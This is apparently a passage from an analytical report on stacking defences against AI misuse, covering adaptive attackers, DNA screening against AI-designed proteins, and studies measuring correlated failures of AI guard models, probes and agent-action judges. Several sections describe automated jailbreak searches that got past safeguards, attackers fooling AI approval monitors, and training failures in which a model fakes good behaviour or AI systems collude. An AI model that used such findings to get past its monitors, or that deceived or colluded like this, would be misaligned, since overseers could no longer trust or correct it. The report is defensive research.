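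Test scores also leave out the gated model's refusals. An attacker without special access has to choose between an open model that will comply and a stronger gated model that may refuse, and whose provider may report the request or close the account. The open model may be more useful to this attacker even though it is weaker. If so, some of the danger arrives before the open model catches up, and the measured lag overstates how long gating delays that danger. The lag is a more accurate measure for an attacker who can already get past the gate, because the open model adds little for them until it is as good as the gated one.

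There is much less evidence for biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. A biological attack also takes laboratory work, so two models with the same score on written questions could differ in how much they help someone in the lab.

Open models are useful for defence. A hospital can run one on its own machines and search its software for flaws without sending any code or patient data to another company. Once the hospital has the file, nobody else can change or withdraw its copy. AISI found open models much cheaper to run than closed ones of similar ability, and some of its safety research needs access to weights. Lambert credits open models with "providing balance" between attack and defence. They matter most to defenders who would never qualify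 for a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing, including volunteers who maintain widely used software.

Those volunteers could reduce their backlog by using the model to write and test fixes. Using it to find more flaws would add to the backlog, which grew in 2026 because reports of flaws arrived faster than anyone could check and repair them. Attackers with the same model need only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

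## One attacker planning against every layer

The fourth premise of the stacking argument is that miss rates stay the same when attackers respond to the layers. The attackers considered so far differ in skill and model access, but most of them stick to one plan. An adaptive attacker learns what the layers do and changes the plan accordingly. A miss rate measured on past attacks poorly predicts how often this attacker will succeed, because it averages over plans that other people chose.

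Suppose last year's attackers used three plans against two layers (invented figures, as in the other worked examples below):

| Plan | Share of last year's attacks | Layer 1 misses | Layer 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All attacks | 100% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Last year's attackers got past both layers 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who has studied the layers will choose plan C and succeed 30% of the time, even though the layers work as they did before. This attacker's chance of success is the success rate of the best available plan.

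The same improvement can affect that figure and the average very differently. A third layer that stopped 90% of attacks under plans A and B, and none under plan C, would cut last year's joint miss rate by a third but leave the best plan's success rate at 30%. Blocking only plan C would lower the best plan's success rate to 1%.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the research on separately written programs to computer security. For two systems that watch a network for intruders, they use the same formula as before: the product of the average miss rates plus the covariance. Each attack counts in those averages according to how often it occurs, and they point out that this mix is "under the control of attackers". If an attacker puts all the weight on one plan, the average gives way to a maximum:

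success rate of the best plan = the largest value, among the available plans, of (miss rate of layer 1 on that plan) × (miss rate of layer 2 on that plan)

To calculate this, defenders need separate miss rates for each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages.

They also answer a more basic objection, common among security specialists at the time, that probability does not apply to deliberate acts because the attacker knows what he is doing. They reply that the attacker is unsure about the system and its owner is unsure about the attacker, so the owner still cannot say when the next new kind of intrusion will succeed. After one succeeds, though, attackers may use the same hole intensively until somebody fixes it. The success rate for new attacks is therefore a poor guide to the days after the first success.

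The American government ran into this problem with biological terrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment that used event trees, as reactor engineers did. A National Research Council committee reviewed it, and *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) lists among the assessment's shortcomings a failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The assessment modelled their decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do.

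*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a National Academies committee report, describes one alternative model with three steps. The government invests in defences too large to hide, the attacker looks at them and picks the most damaging option left, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The committee calls this model very conservative because the government has to prepare for the worst attack. The model assumes the attacker wants exactly what the government fears, so if the attacker wants something else, the government does better than the model predicts.

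Ezell and colleagues defended the ordinary method, saying there was "no fundamental difference" between estimating probabilities for terrorism and for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) quote them in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* and reply with an example in which plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000.

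Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, but protecting against both plans is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. B has a 40% chance of not working, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The gain is small and the numbers are made up, but the example shows that a perfectly accurate estimate can still lead to the wrong decision if the attacker will know more by the time of the attack. If the attacker's research could reveal only a little, protecting against B alone would be right.

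Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, so they disagree with Ezell and colleagues less than it first appears. An estimate of the attacker's choice is useful if it accounts for the attacker's research. Last year's average is likely to be too optimistic if it isn't adjusted for that research. Assuming that the attacker will use the best plan the defenders can think of is too pessimistic if no real attacker would find that plan, and too optimistic if an attacker finds a better one that the defenders overlooked.

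### When more layers still help

How much extra layers help against an adaptive attacker depends largely on whether one plan can get past them all. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find web addresses. Any one server should be able to keep the service running. If each has a separate, well-chosen password, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If they all share a flaw, it takes hardly any more work. And if damage to one server can spread to the rest, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start.

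Defenders do best when whatever helps a plan past one layer hurts it at the next. Suppose each of two layers misses 80% of attacks designed to beat it but only 5% of attacks designed to beat the other, and a compromise plan gets past each layer 20% of the time. An attacker facing only one layer would succeed 80% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 64% for the pair. But no plan beats both layers more than 4% of the time, whether the attacker specialises (0.8 × 0.05) or compromises (0.2 × 0.2), so the layers are a superadditive defence. If a single plan could get past each layer 80% of the time, the attacker would succeed against both 64% of the time.

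Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to pass the others. They found that most proposals for diversity in computer security did not attempt this, and instead used different components in the hope that the same attack would not defeat them all.

DNA suppliers have two layers of this sort, sequence checks and customer checks, since changing the ordered sequence doesn't change the customer's identity. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) describes customer checks as an independent safeguard, but not a substitute for sequence checks. "Independent" here means that the two checks examine different things. Littlewood and Strigini warn against confusing this with failing independently, and a well-funded attacker might be good at getting past both.

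The second condition is what an attacker learns from failing. Against layers that missed 20%, 30% and 40% of attacks, an attacker who could repeat whatever worked needed about 11 tries instead of 42, but this requires knowing which layer stopped the plan. If the layers operate months apart, the attacker can tell from how far the plan got. Checks that operate together can hide this information if they all return the same refusal.

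An attacker can also gain by choosing when to attack. If two layers are each out of action on one day in 20, independently of each other, both are down on one day in 400, so an attack on a random day has a 0.25% chance of finding both down. But an attacker who can see when the layers are down and is willing to wait will get an opening after about 13 months on average. Reason's shifting holes endanger a careless organisation when they happen to line up, but this attacker can watch for that moment. Brown and Cox similarly point out that patient attackers succeed more often when they do attack, so a success rate means little without knowing how long the attackers were prepared to wait.

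The time and money each try takes also matter. If the best plan works once in 100 tries, an attacker needs 100 tries on average. AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 in computing, so 100 would cost $4,600. If each try took a small group three months in a laboratory, 100 would take 25 years. Adding layers may therefore protect well against an attack that requires slow, expensive work, but poorly against one that a computer can repeat quickly.

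### Free retries and the chance of arrest

Suppose the best available plan gets past one layer on 10% of tries, and each further layer also misses 10% of the tries that reach it. A second layer raises the average number of tries needed to succeed from 10 to 100, and a third raises it to 1,000. But an attacker who loses nothing by failing and keeps trying is still certain to succeed eventually.

Now suppose that each failed try brings a 20% chance of arrest, which ends the campaign. If s is the chance that a try succeeds and c is the chance of arrest after a failure, then

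chance of ever succeeding = s / (s + c × (1 − s))

With one layer, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 36%. With two layers it is 4.8%.

| Layers | Success per try | Eventual success, free retries | Eventual success, 1% chance of arrest | Eventual success, 20% chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 92% | 36% |
| 2 | 1% | 100% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

With a 20% chance of arrest, each additional layer cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of seven to ten, close to what the stacking argument implies. With a 1% chance of arrest, the second layer cuts it by less than half. Lohn's result about discovering attackers before they succeed relied on the same effect, although the defenders in that case made repairs instead of arrests.

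These figures are for an attacker who learns nothing from a failure. If each failure shows which layer stopped the plan, and the attacker can repeat whatever worked at the earlier layers, the attacker has a 36% chance of beating each layer before being arrested. The chance of eventual success is then 13% with two layers (0.36 × 0.36) and about 5% with three, which is nine times the three-layer figure in the table.

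The risk of arrest after a failed attempt will deter some attackers. An attacker who weighs the gain from success against the harm from arrest should go ahead only if the gain is more than c × (1 − s) / s times the harm, where s is the chance of success and c is the chance of arrest after a failure. If c is 20% and the chance of success is 10% with one layer, 1% with two and 0.1% with three, the gain must be more than 1.8, about 20 and about 200 times the harm, respectively. In this calculation, adding layers increases deterrence as long as somebody investigates the failures.

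The calculation probably overstates how well real defences work. An AI model's refusal often leads to nothing worse than a closed account, and Alibaba moved its copying to other accounts, so an attacker can retry almost without penalty. Hackers working for a state from within its territory have little reason to expect arrest, and the ideologically driven groups RAND describes may not fear it. Following up suspicious orders and requests may do more against repeat attackers than another filter would, but investigators would have to tell the attacks apart from a far larger number of honest mistakes.

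### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Two recent contests show defenders and adaptive opponents responding to each other. In the first, researchers acted as the opponents. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, then tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could detect them. The software could not do so reliably, and thousands got through. The researchers then developed and deployed patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

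The software was working as before, but it had never received this kind of order, and its miss rate on natural sequences did not predict how it would perform. The patches are good evidence that a layer can recover. But the defenders learned about the gap because the researchers worked with people from screening companies and DNA suppliers to close it, whereas a real attacker would have kept it secret.

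The follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four patched tools also worked on short pieces of the altered sequences. Without further changes, two remained robust on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. American guidelines from 2024 called for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommended 50 by October 2026. Of the other two tools, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless sequences. Upgraded versions of both did better.

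Wittmann and colleagues conclude that even a determined adversary would be likely to have orders flagged, which seems fair for the design tools in wide use now. However, the test included only altered proteins that at least three of the four screening tools had already flagged when whole. This was a sensible way to find out whether shorter pieces are harder to recognise, but it does not measure how often an attacker's best available plan would succeed.

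A laboratory study with harmless proteins offers some reassurance. It suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that escapes the patched software and still works. If so, the attacker faces two conflicting demands, as in the example where no plan did better than 4%. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. Software that judges what a sequence does, instead of what it resembles, is not yet ready for use. For very short pieces, they think suppliers will probably also need to look at who the customer is and what else has been ordered.

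### A spy group that rebuilt its tools

The second contest involved real attackers. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity.

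When defenders detected a tool, attackers used to have to do the work of making another. Anthropic thinks AI has reversed this, so that capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The report omits how many of the group's attempts failed, so it gives no miss rate. Anthropic's claim also applies mainly to products that detect already known tools. A layer that detects something else, such as a large data transfer at an odd hour, would not necessarily fail when those products do.

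A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a plan that works, defenders then need 10 days to notice and block it, and the attackers start over. The attackers have a working plan for 10 days out of every 40, or 25% of the time. If AI cuts their search to five days, they have a working plan for 10 days out of every 15, or 67% of the time. To get back to 25%, the defenders would have to respond in less than two days.

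Few attackers seem to be as responsive as the Russian group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had used AI for work related to evading defences. Only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, which requires decisions on the spot. Most of these people were therefore using AI to prepare for defences in advance, and fewer used it to adapt once they were inside.

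The proportion of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of that year to 56% in the second six, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it leaves out attackers who adapted well enough to avoid notice.

### Secret checks, delayed responses and fast updates

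An attacker can plan around a check only by knowing or guessing what it looks for. Suppose a supplier has time for one of two checks on each order. The first always stops plan A and never stops plan B, and the second does the reverse. If attackers know which check the supplier will use, they can choose the plan that always gets past it. If the supplier picks a check at random for each order and keeps the choice secret, either plan works only half the time, even though the supplier does no more checking than before.

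MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA* describes a screening system built on this principle. It compares DNA orders with pieces that its designers pick at random from dangerous sequences, so attackers can know how the system works without knowing which pieces are on the list. To be confident of avoiding the list, they would have to change so much of a sequence that it would probably not work. The designers also remove pieces that match known harmless sequences. During development, they projected about one false alarm in all of 2030, which would avoid most of the usual drawback of an additional layer.

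But secrecy creates a new dependence. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, describes how the system uses cryptography intended to keep both the orders and the list of hazards secret. If the list leaked, every supplier relying on it would lose the advantage of secrecy at the same time.

Too much secrecy would also weaken deterrence, because a check can't deter attackers who don't know it exists. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can sometimes reduce the threat by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. In their example, an attacker who can find out in advance whether each of two plans would work has a 28% chance of learning that both would fail, and then does not attack. Defenders can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and deterrence by announcing that the checks exist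 and that people investigate failures, while keeping the details secret. They have more reason to advertise a strong layer than a weak one.

Defenders also gain time by delaying the attacker's discovery of their response. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a repeating cycle in Facebook's contest with spammers and fraudsters. An attack runs unnoticed, the company detects it and prepares a response, the response works, and eventually the attackers notice and change their methods. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the others. For instance, it could hide a suspected fraudster's messages from everyone but him, so that he might not realise anything had changed.

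Hiding detection from an attacker works best when defenders can still block the harm. An AI company can delay closing an account so that its owner doesn't learn which request exposed them, but the owner can still do damage if the account stays fully open in the meantime. A DNA supplier can hold an order for review without saying why, though honest customers will have to wait too.

Stein and colleagues also recommend basing checks on features that are hard for attackers to change. An attacker can easily reword a message, but sending it from different internet addresses takes money or hijacked computers. A feature that is hard to change may be worth using even if it separates attackers from ordinary users less accurately at first, because its accuracy will last longer.

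Facebook also accepted less accurate checks in exchange for speed. It preferred to respond to an attack today, when it affected 1,000 users, with a 2% false-alarm rate than to respond tomorrow, when it affected 100,000, with a 1% rate. In one fraud campaign that spread through stolen accounts, Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour and began responding immediately. It could respond this quickly because it ran the whole service and could change its checks without restarting them.

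The layers that protect against AI misuse belong to many organisations, and some change much more slowly than others. A developer may be able to update a classifier within hours. Screening companies have to revise and test their software before suppliers can install the new version. A hospital's old machine may stay vulnerable for years because nobody makes patches for it any more. An attacker who wants a plan that keeps working therefore has reason to exploit weaknesses in the slowest layers, which faster classifier updates will not fix.

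## Measuring whether AI safeguards fail independently

Most of the figures for dependence so far were invented or came from ordinary software. To find out how much real AI safeguards depend on each other, testers have to run the same attacks against two of them and count how many get past each one and how many get past both.

Suppose a tester writes down 1 when a layer misses an attack and 0 when it stops one, and does this for both layers. The correlation between the two columns, usually written φ (phi), is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. If the layers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, then

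joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the prediction for independent layers. The remaining term is the covariance of the two columns, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. A column of 0s and 1s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This formula uses only test results, while Littlewood and Miller's similar-looking formula uses the covariance of two difficulties, which nobody can observe directly.

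If two hypothetical layers each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0, 1.9% when it is 0.1, and 5.5% when it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but here it nearly doubles the joint miss rate. The same correlation has a larger proportional effect on better layers. If each layer misses only 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

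The correlation (φ) between two layers' failures can be low even when those failures overlap as much as possible. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 50%, φ is at most about 0.1, a value it reaches only when the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses.

With more than two layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the joint miss rate, so testers have to count the attacks that get past every layer. For example, if three layers each miss half of all attacks and no two are correlated, the share of attacks that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Full independence would give 12.5%.

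### The same request, the same input and the whole stack

The formula leaves open what counts as the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that people tend to treat as one:

- **Same request.** Testers attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests the model ends up answering. Each safeguard may have failed on a different wording of the request.
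- **Same input.** Testers give both safeguards exactly the same text and see whether both miss it. The formula for the joint miss rate applies to this quantity, because every safeguard in a working stack faces the same input.
- **Whole stack.** Testers attack all the safeguards together and count the harmful requests that the model answers.

How often two safeguards fail on the same requests doesn't predict how often they fail on the same inputs. Suppose an attacker can get 80 of 100 requests past safeguard A with one set of wordings, and the same 80 past safeguard B with a different set. The safeguards fail on the same requests, but if each stops every wording that gets past the other, they never fail on the same input. Neither result shows whether an attacker who faced both safeguards could find wordings that get past both, because neither test included a search for them. Safeguards may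 also behave differently in combination, for instance when one changes the text that another receives.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards. Two were statistical filters that look for abnormal text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activity. The others were a guard model (a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers), an added instruction urging the model to refuse, and a procedure that answers several altered copies of a request and uses the majority result. They applied these safeguards to two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. They then used an automated search to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs, and had another AI model grade the answers.

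They also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. Safeguards can't have caused that correlation, so the correlation between two safeguards has to exceed 0.62 before anyone can attribute it to that particular pair.

No pair's correlation was clearly higher than the control's. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, which would suggest a serious shared weakness if there were no control to compare them with. Five pairs exceeded the control's average, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind that average differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because it blocked nearly everything and so had very few misses to share.

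A correlation of around 0.6 means the safeguards are far from independent. They fail together so often that each adds little to the other, whatever the reason. The study found that on Vicuna, 71% of the association came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, the same effect that attackers of differing skill produce. On Llama 2, the share was only 34%. A designer therefore could not use these correlations to decide which safeguards to combine.

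In the same-input test, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the attack prompts through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, but four of the others blocked between none and 30. Two safeguards that blocked nothing had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model, because neither was doing anything. The test used only one of the three runs, but it shows that testers should also run the same inputs through the unprotected model, which takes little extra work.

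The separate tests imply a failure rate for the whole stack, which is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this rate with the result of running the search against the assembled safeguards.

| Stack | Miss rate of best single safeguard | Implied by separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model, Vicuna | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
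| Six safeguards, no guard model, Llama 2 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| All seven safeguards, Vicuna | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Based on separate tests of the six safeguards on Vicuna, a developer would expect the combination to beat the best single safeguard by 17 percentage points, but the actual gain was seven. On Llama 2, the six together did no better than the best one alone. The four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled on Vicuna also did no better than the best one alone. With all seven safeguards, the differences are too small to interpret, and the guard model provides almost all the protection.

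Multiplying the six miss rates on Vicuna would have given about 14%, far below even the implied figure. Part of that gap is an error in the method, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals and the product counts them six times. Testers can make the same mistake whenever they measure several safeguards on top of the same model and report each result as if it belonged to the safeguard alone.

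The guard model's 3% miss rate also depended on the attack. It was 19% against a second kind of automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries. One of the statistical filters blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack and none from the main search. When two companies test their safeguards against different attacks, their published miss rates cannot be combined, even if the correlation is known.

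### False refusals in the assembled stack

In the separate tests, the safeguards' false refusals overlapped, which should spare some legitimate users. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave Vicuna 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Sixty were refused under at least one of the seven safeguards, compared with the 81 expected if the refusals were independent.

But the combined safeguards refused 83 requests, including 23 that Vicuna had answered with each safeguard on its own. These extra refusals occur because two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it produces its answer, and the probes then examine the altered result. The combination also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a separate sample. A system that refuses this much is unusable, but a developer who tested each safeguard separately would not have found the problem.

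### How far these results carry

Both models are small and old, and commercial safeguards are probably better than most of these seven. An AI grader also decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers checked 618 of the hardest or most disputed answers by hand and found that the grader had missed some harmful ones, though correcting the labels did not change the comparison with the control. The percentages are not a reliable guide to a current system. The finding that testing safeguards separately overstates their combined protection seems more likely to hold elsewhere, because attackers can search for inputs that beat several safeguards at once, and safeguards in other systems can also interfere with each other.

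A harder problem is that this kind of study works only on safeguards that fail fairly often. On Llama 2, the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the control became too unstable to use. After two runs the control averaged 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which would have confirmed the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and the apparent confirmation disappeared. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not know how to measure correlated failure among safeguards that work well, which are the ones people most want to rely on.

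### AI judges and a rule filter

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so some developers add gates that check each action before it happens. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such gates on 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that the gates should have blocked. One gate was a filter that compared the text of each action with 174 written rules. The other four were AI judges, general chat models that read each action and decided whether to allow it.

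Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. They had 29 misses in common, compared with about six if their misses were independent. The rule filter missed more actions than either judge but shared seven misses with one of them, about as many as would be expected by chance. The correlations in the table follow from these rates and the two-layer formula.

| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted together | Missed together | Correlation | Effective number of layers |
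|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rule filter and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 | 2.1 |

Although the filter is a weaker gate than a second judge, pairing a judge with the filter lets through a quarter as many dangerous actions as pairing two judges.

Using a judge from another company made little difference. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model together provided about as much protection as 1.3 independent layers, so whatever makes chat models miss the same actions is not specific to one developer.

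### The effective number of layers

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If n independent layers each miss a fraction g of attacks, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

When the layers have different miss rates, Yang uses their geometric mean for g. For two layers this is the square root of p₁p₂, so two independent layers always count as exactly two. The two judges count as ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The second judge therefore adds about 0.3 of a layer, though it costs as much to run as the first.

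The scale does not always start at one. Because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the better layer's own, the effective number has a floor:

floor = ln(miss rate of the best layer) / ln(g)

If both layers have the same miss rate, the floor is 1. But if one misses 1% of attacks and the other 50%, g is about 7% and the floor is 1.74, so a second layer that added nothing would seem to be worth three-quarters of a layer. Yang's data include a real example, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86% of the dangerous actions. When it was paired with the judges, the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so its scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are weaker evidence of independence than they appear. For the two pairs in the table, the floors are 1.00 and 1.06, so unequal miss rates barely inflate their scores.

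A stack can also score high without being safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks score 2 but let a quarter of attacks through. The filter missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing and similar work, which its rules were not written for. It did far better on the other two collections, but its developers had tuned it on one and added rules after seeing its mistakes on the other. Its overall miss rate of 13.4% therefore probably understates how often it would miss dangerous actions that its developers have not seen.

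Making a layer more accurate may not improve the stack either. Yang added rules for cloud systems to the filter, which cut its misses by a fifth. But a group of three judges had already caught every action that the filter newly caught, so a stack combining the filter and the judges gained nothing. Developers usually report a gate's accuracy on its own, which in this case would have shown an improvement even though the stack caught no more actions than before.

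### Weighing the filter's result

Yang found no correlation between the filter and the judges but did not call them independent, which is right given how few misses they shared. The filter and the judge in the table had only seven joint misses, so their effective number could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang set a formal test for independence before collecting most of the final data, and none of the filter's pairs passed it.

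The evidence for independence is weaker on harder material. Yang ran the filter and three judges on 558 risky scripts from another research team, and each missed most of them. When the filter was paired with each judge, their failures were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence, as one would expect if some scripts are hard for every kind of gate.

The miss rate also depends on how referrals are counted. A judge may refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and the table counts each referral as a success. By this count, the OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions, but it missed 9.8% if nobody reviews the referrals. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, although the contrast between the two pairs in the table did not. A company that uses the 1.4% figure is assuming it has another layer of protection, human reviewers, whose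 miss rate Yang did not measure.

The study's most important limitation is that no attacker adapted to the gates. Yang used a fixed list of actions, so the 1.3% in the table is best read as an average over that list. Yang also warns that a score near two does not imply protection against someone who targets the cases both layers miss. An attacker who knew the filter's rules could avoid them all, leaving the judge as the only working layer. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that shared errors on ordinary payments barely predicted which of twelve small AI monitors an attacker could fool together, whereas reading the same source of evidence predicted it well.

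### Seven ways to train a safe model

Dung and Mai studied the same problem by argument rather than measurement. They considered whether each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely would fail under each of seven conditions. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI ability, a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and training that carries over poorly to new situations.

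Three of the techniques are easy to add to current methods. In one, people score a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In another, an AI model does the scoring, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and that the two that can involve AI supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer that used all three might count them as three layers of protection when together they provide little more than one would.

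They found that debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, bad generalisation from training is the only condition that makes both fail. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, so the pair is worth researching but can't yet be counted as a layer of protection.

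The number of conditions that two techniques share doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Two techniques could share six conditions but rarely fail together because all six are unlikely, or share only one but often fail together because it occurs constantly. The judgements are also tentative, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. Their table marks one technique, in which a person splits a task into parts for several AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text describes it as prone to both.

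Even so, the comparison helps in deciding what to test. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if its failures are largely unrelated to those of the others, and measurements of Yang's rule filter show this approach working. The analysis is also somewhat relevant to misuse, because a model's refusals come largely from this kind of training.

### AI safeguards paired with hardening

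None of these three studies tested an AI safeguard together with DNA screening, software patching or any other hardening layer, although the case for combining access restrictions with hardening depends on such pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around a single model, and Yang tested gates around an agent. Dung and Mai compared training techniques and left out monitoring, governance and the rest of society. Bengio and colleagues describe "important evidence gaps" about how well even the technical safeguards work in the real world.

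Yang found that a rule filter and an AI judge failed on different actions. A DNA supplier's checks and a chatbot's refusals have even less in common, so they may also fail on different attacks, at least when the attackers are ordinary. But the filter's advantage shrank on harder cases, and a skilled biologist might be a hard case for both the AI company and the supplier.

No single input can test both an AI model's safeguards and a DNA supplier's checks, because the model receives questions and the supplier receives orders. Testers would have to follow complete attack plans, asking the model for help and then placing a harmless test order designed to trigger the supplier's checks. They would also need to record the supplier's response in cases where the model refused, because otherwise they could not tell whether the two layers fail independently.

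Suppose gating misses 20% of such plans and screening misses 10% (both invented figures). If the layers were independent, 2% of plans would get past both, and a correlation of only 0.2 would raise that to 4.4%. A test would need roughly 300 plans to usually tell these cases apart, with about six getting past both layers if they were independent and about 13 if they were correlated. If each layer missed only 1%, just one plan in 10,000 would get past both under independence, and few developers or suppliers could test enough plans to check.

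## The same AI model inside several defensive layers

An AI company's refusals and a DNA supplier's customer checks are more likely to miss the same attacks if both run on the same foundation model, a general AI model on which many products are built. A supplier that uses one to vet customers gains a layer of protection, but that layer depends on the company that runs the model.

The Claude family of models is already part of both an access restriction and a hardening layer. Claude's own refusals help to restrict access to it, and the organisations in Project Glasswing use a Claude model to find software flaws so that they can patch them.

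DNA suppliers could add another overlap by using general AI models to check their customers. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), Acelas, Palya and colleagues gave five such models the details of 41 researchers, each with a simulated order for a potentially dangerous sequence. The models checked, for example, whether the customers worked where they claimed to and whether they were on a sanctions list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 90.2% of the checks and two human experts in 89.0%. With Gemini gathering the information and a person making the final decision, each customer cost $1.18 to check, compared with $14.04 for a person working alone. Suppliers can already get a tool for this, called Cliver, according to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026).

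Other uses are at different stages. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reports that in May Anthropic released a ready-made agent for checking a firm's new customers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In it, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those.

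| Job | AI involved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests to Claude | Claude | In use |
| Finding software flaws for defenders to patch | Claude, in Project Glasswing | In use |
| Checking a firm's new customers | Anthropic's ready-made agent | Available |
| Checking a DNA supplier's customers | Five general models | Tested, and a ready-made tool is available |
| Patching software without human help | Several systems in DARPA's contest | Tested |
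| Screening chats for misuse, or monitoring a network | Any of the same models | Overlap possible |

### Blind spots, lost access and bad updates

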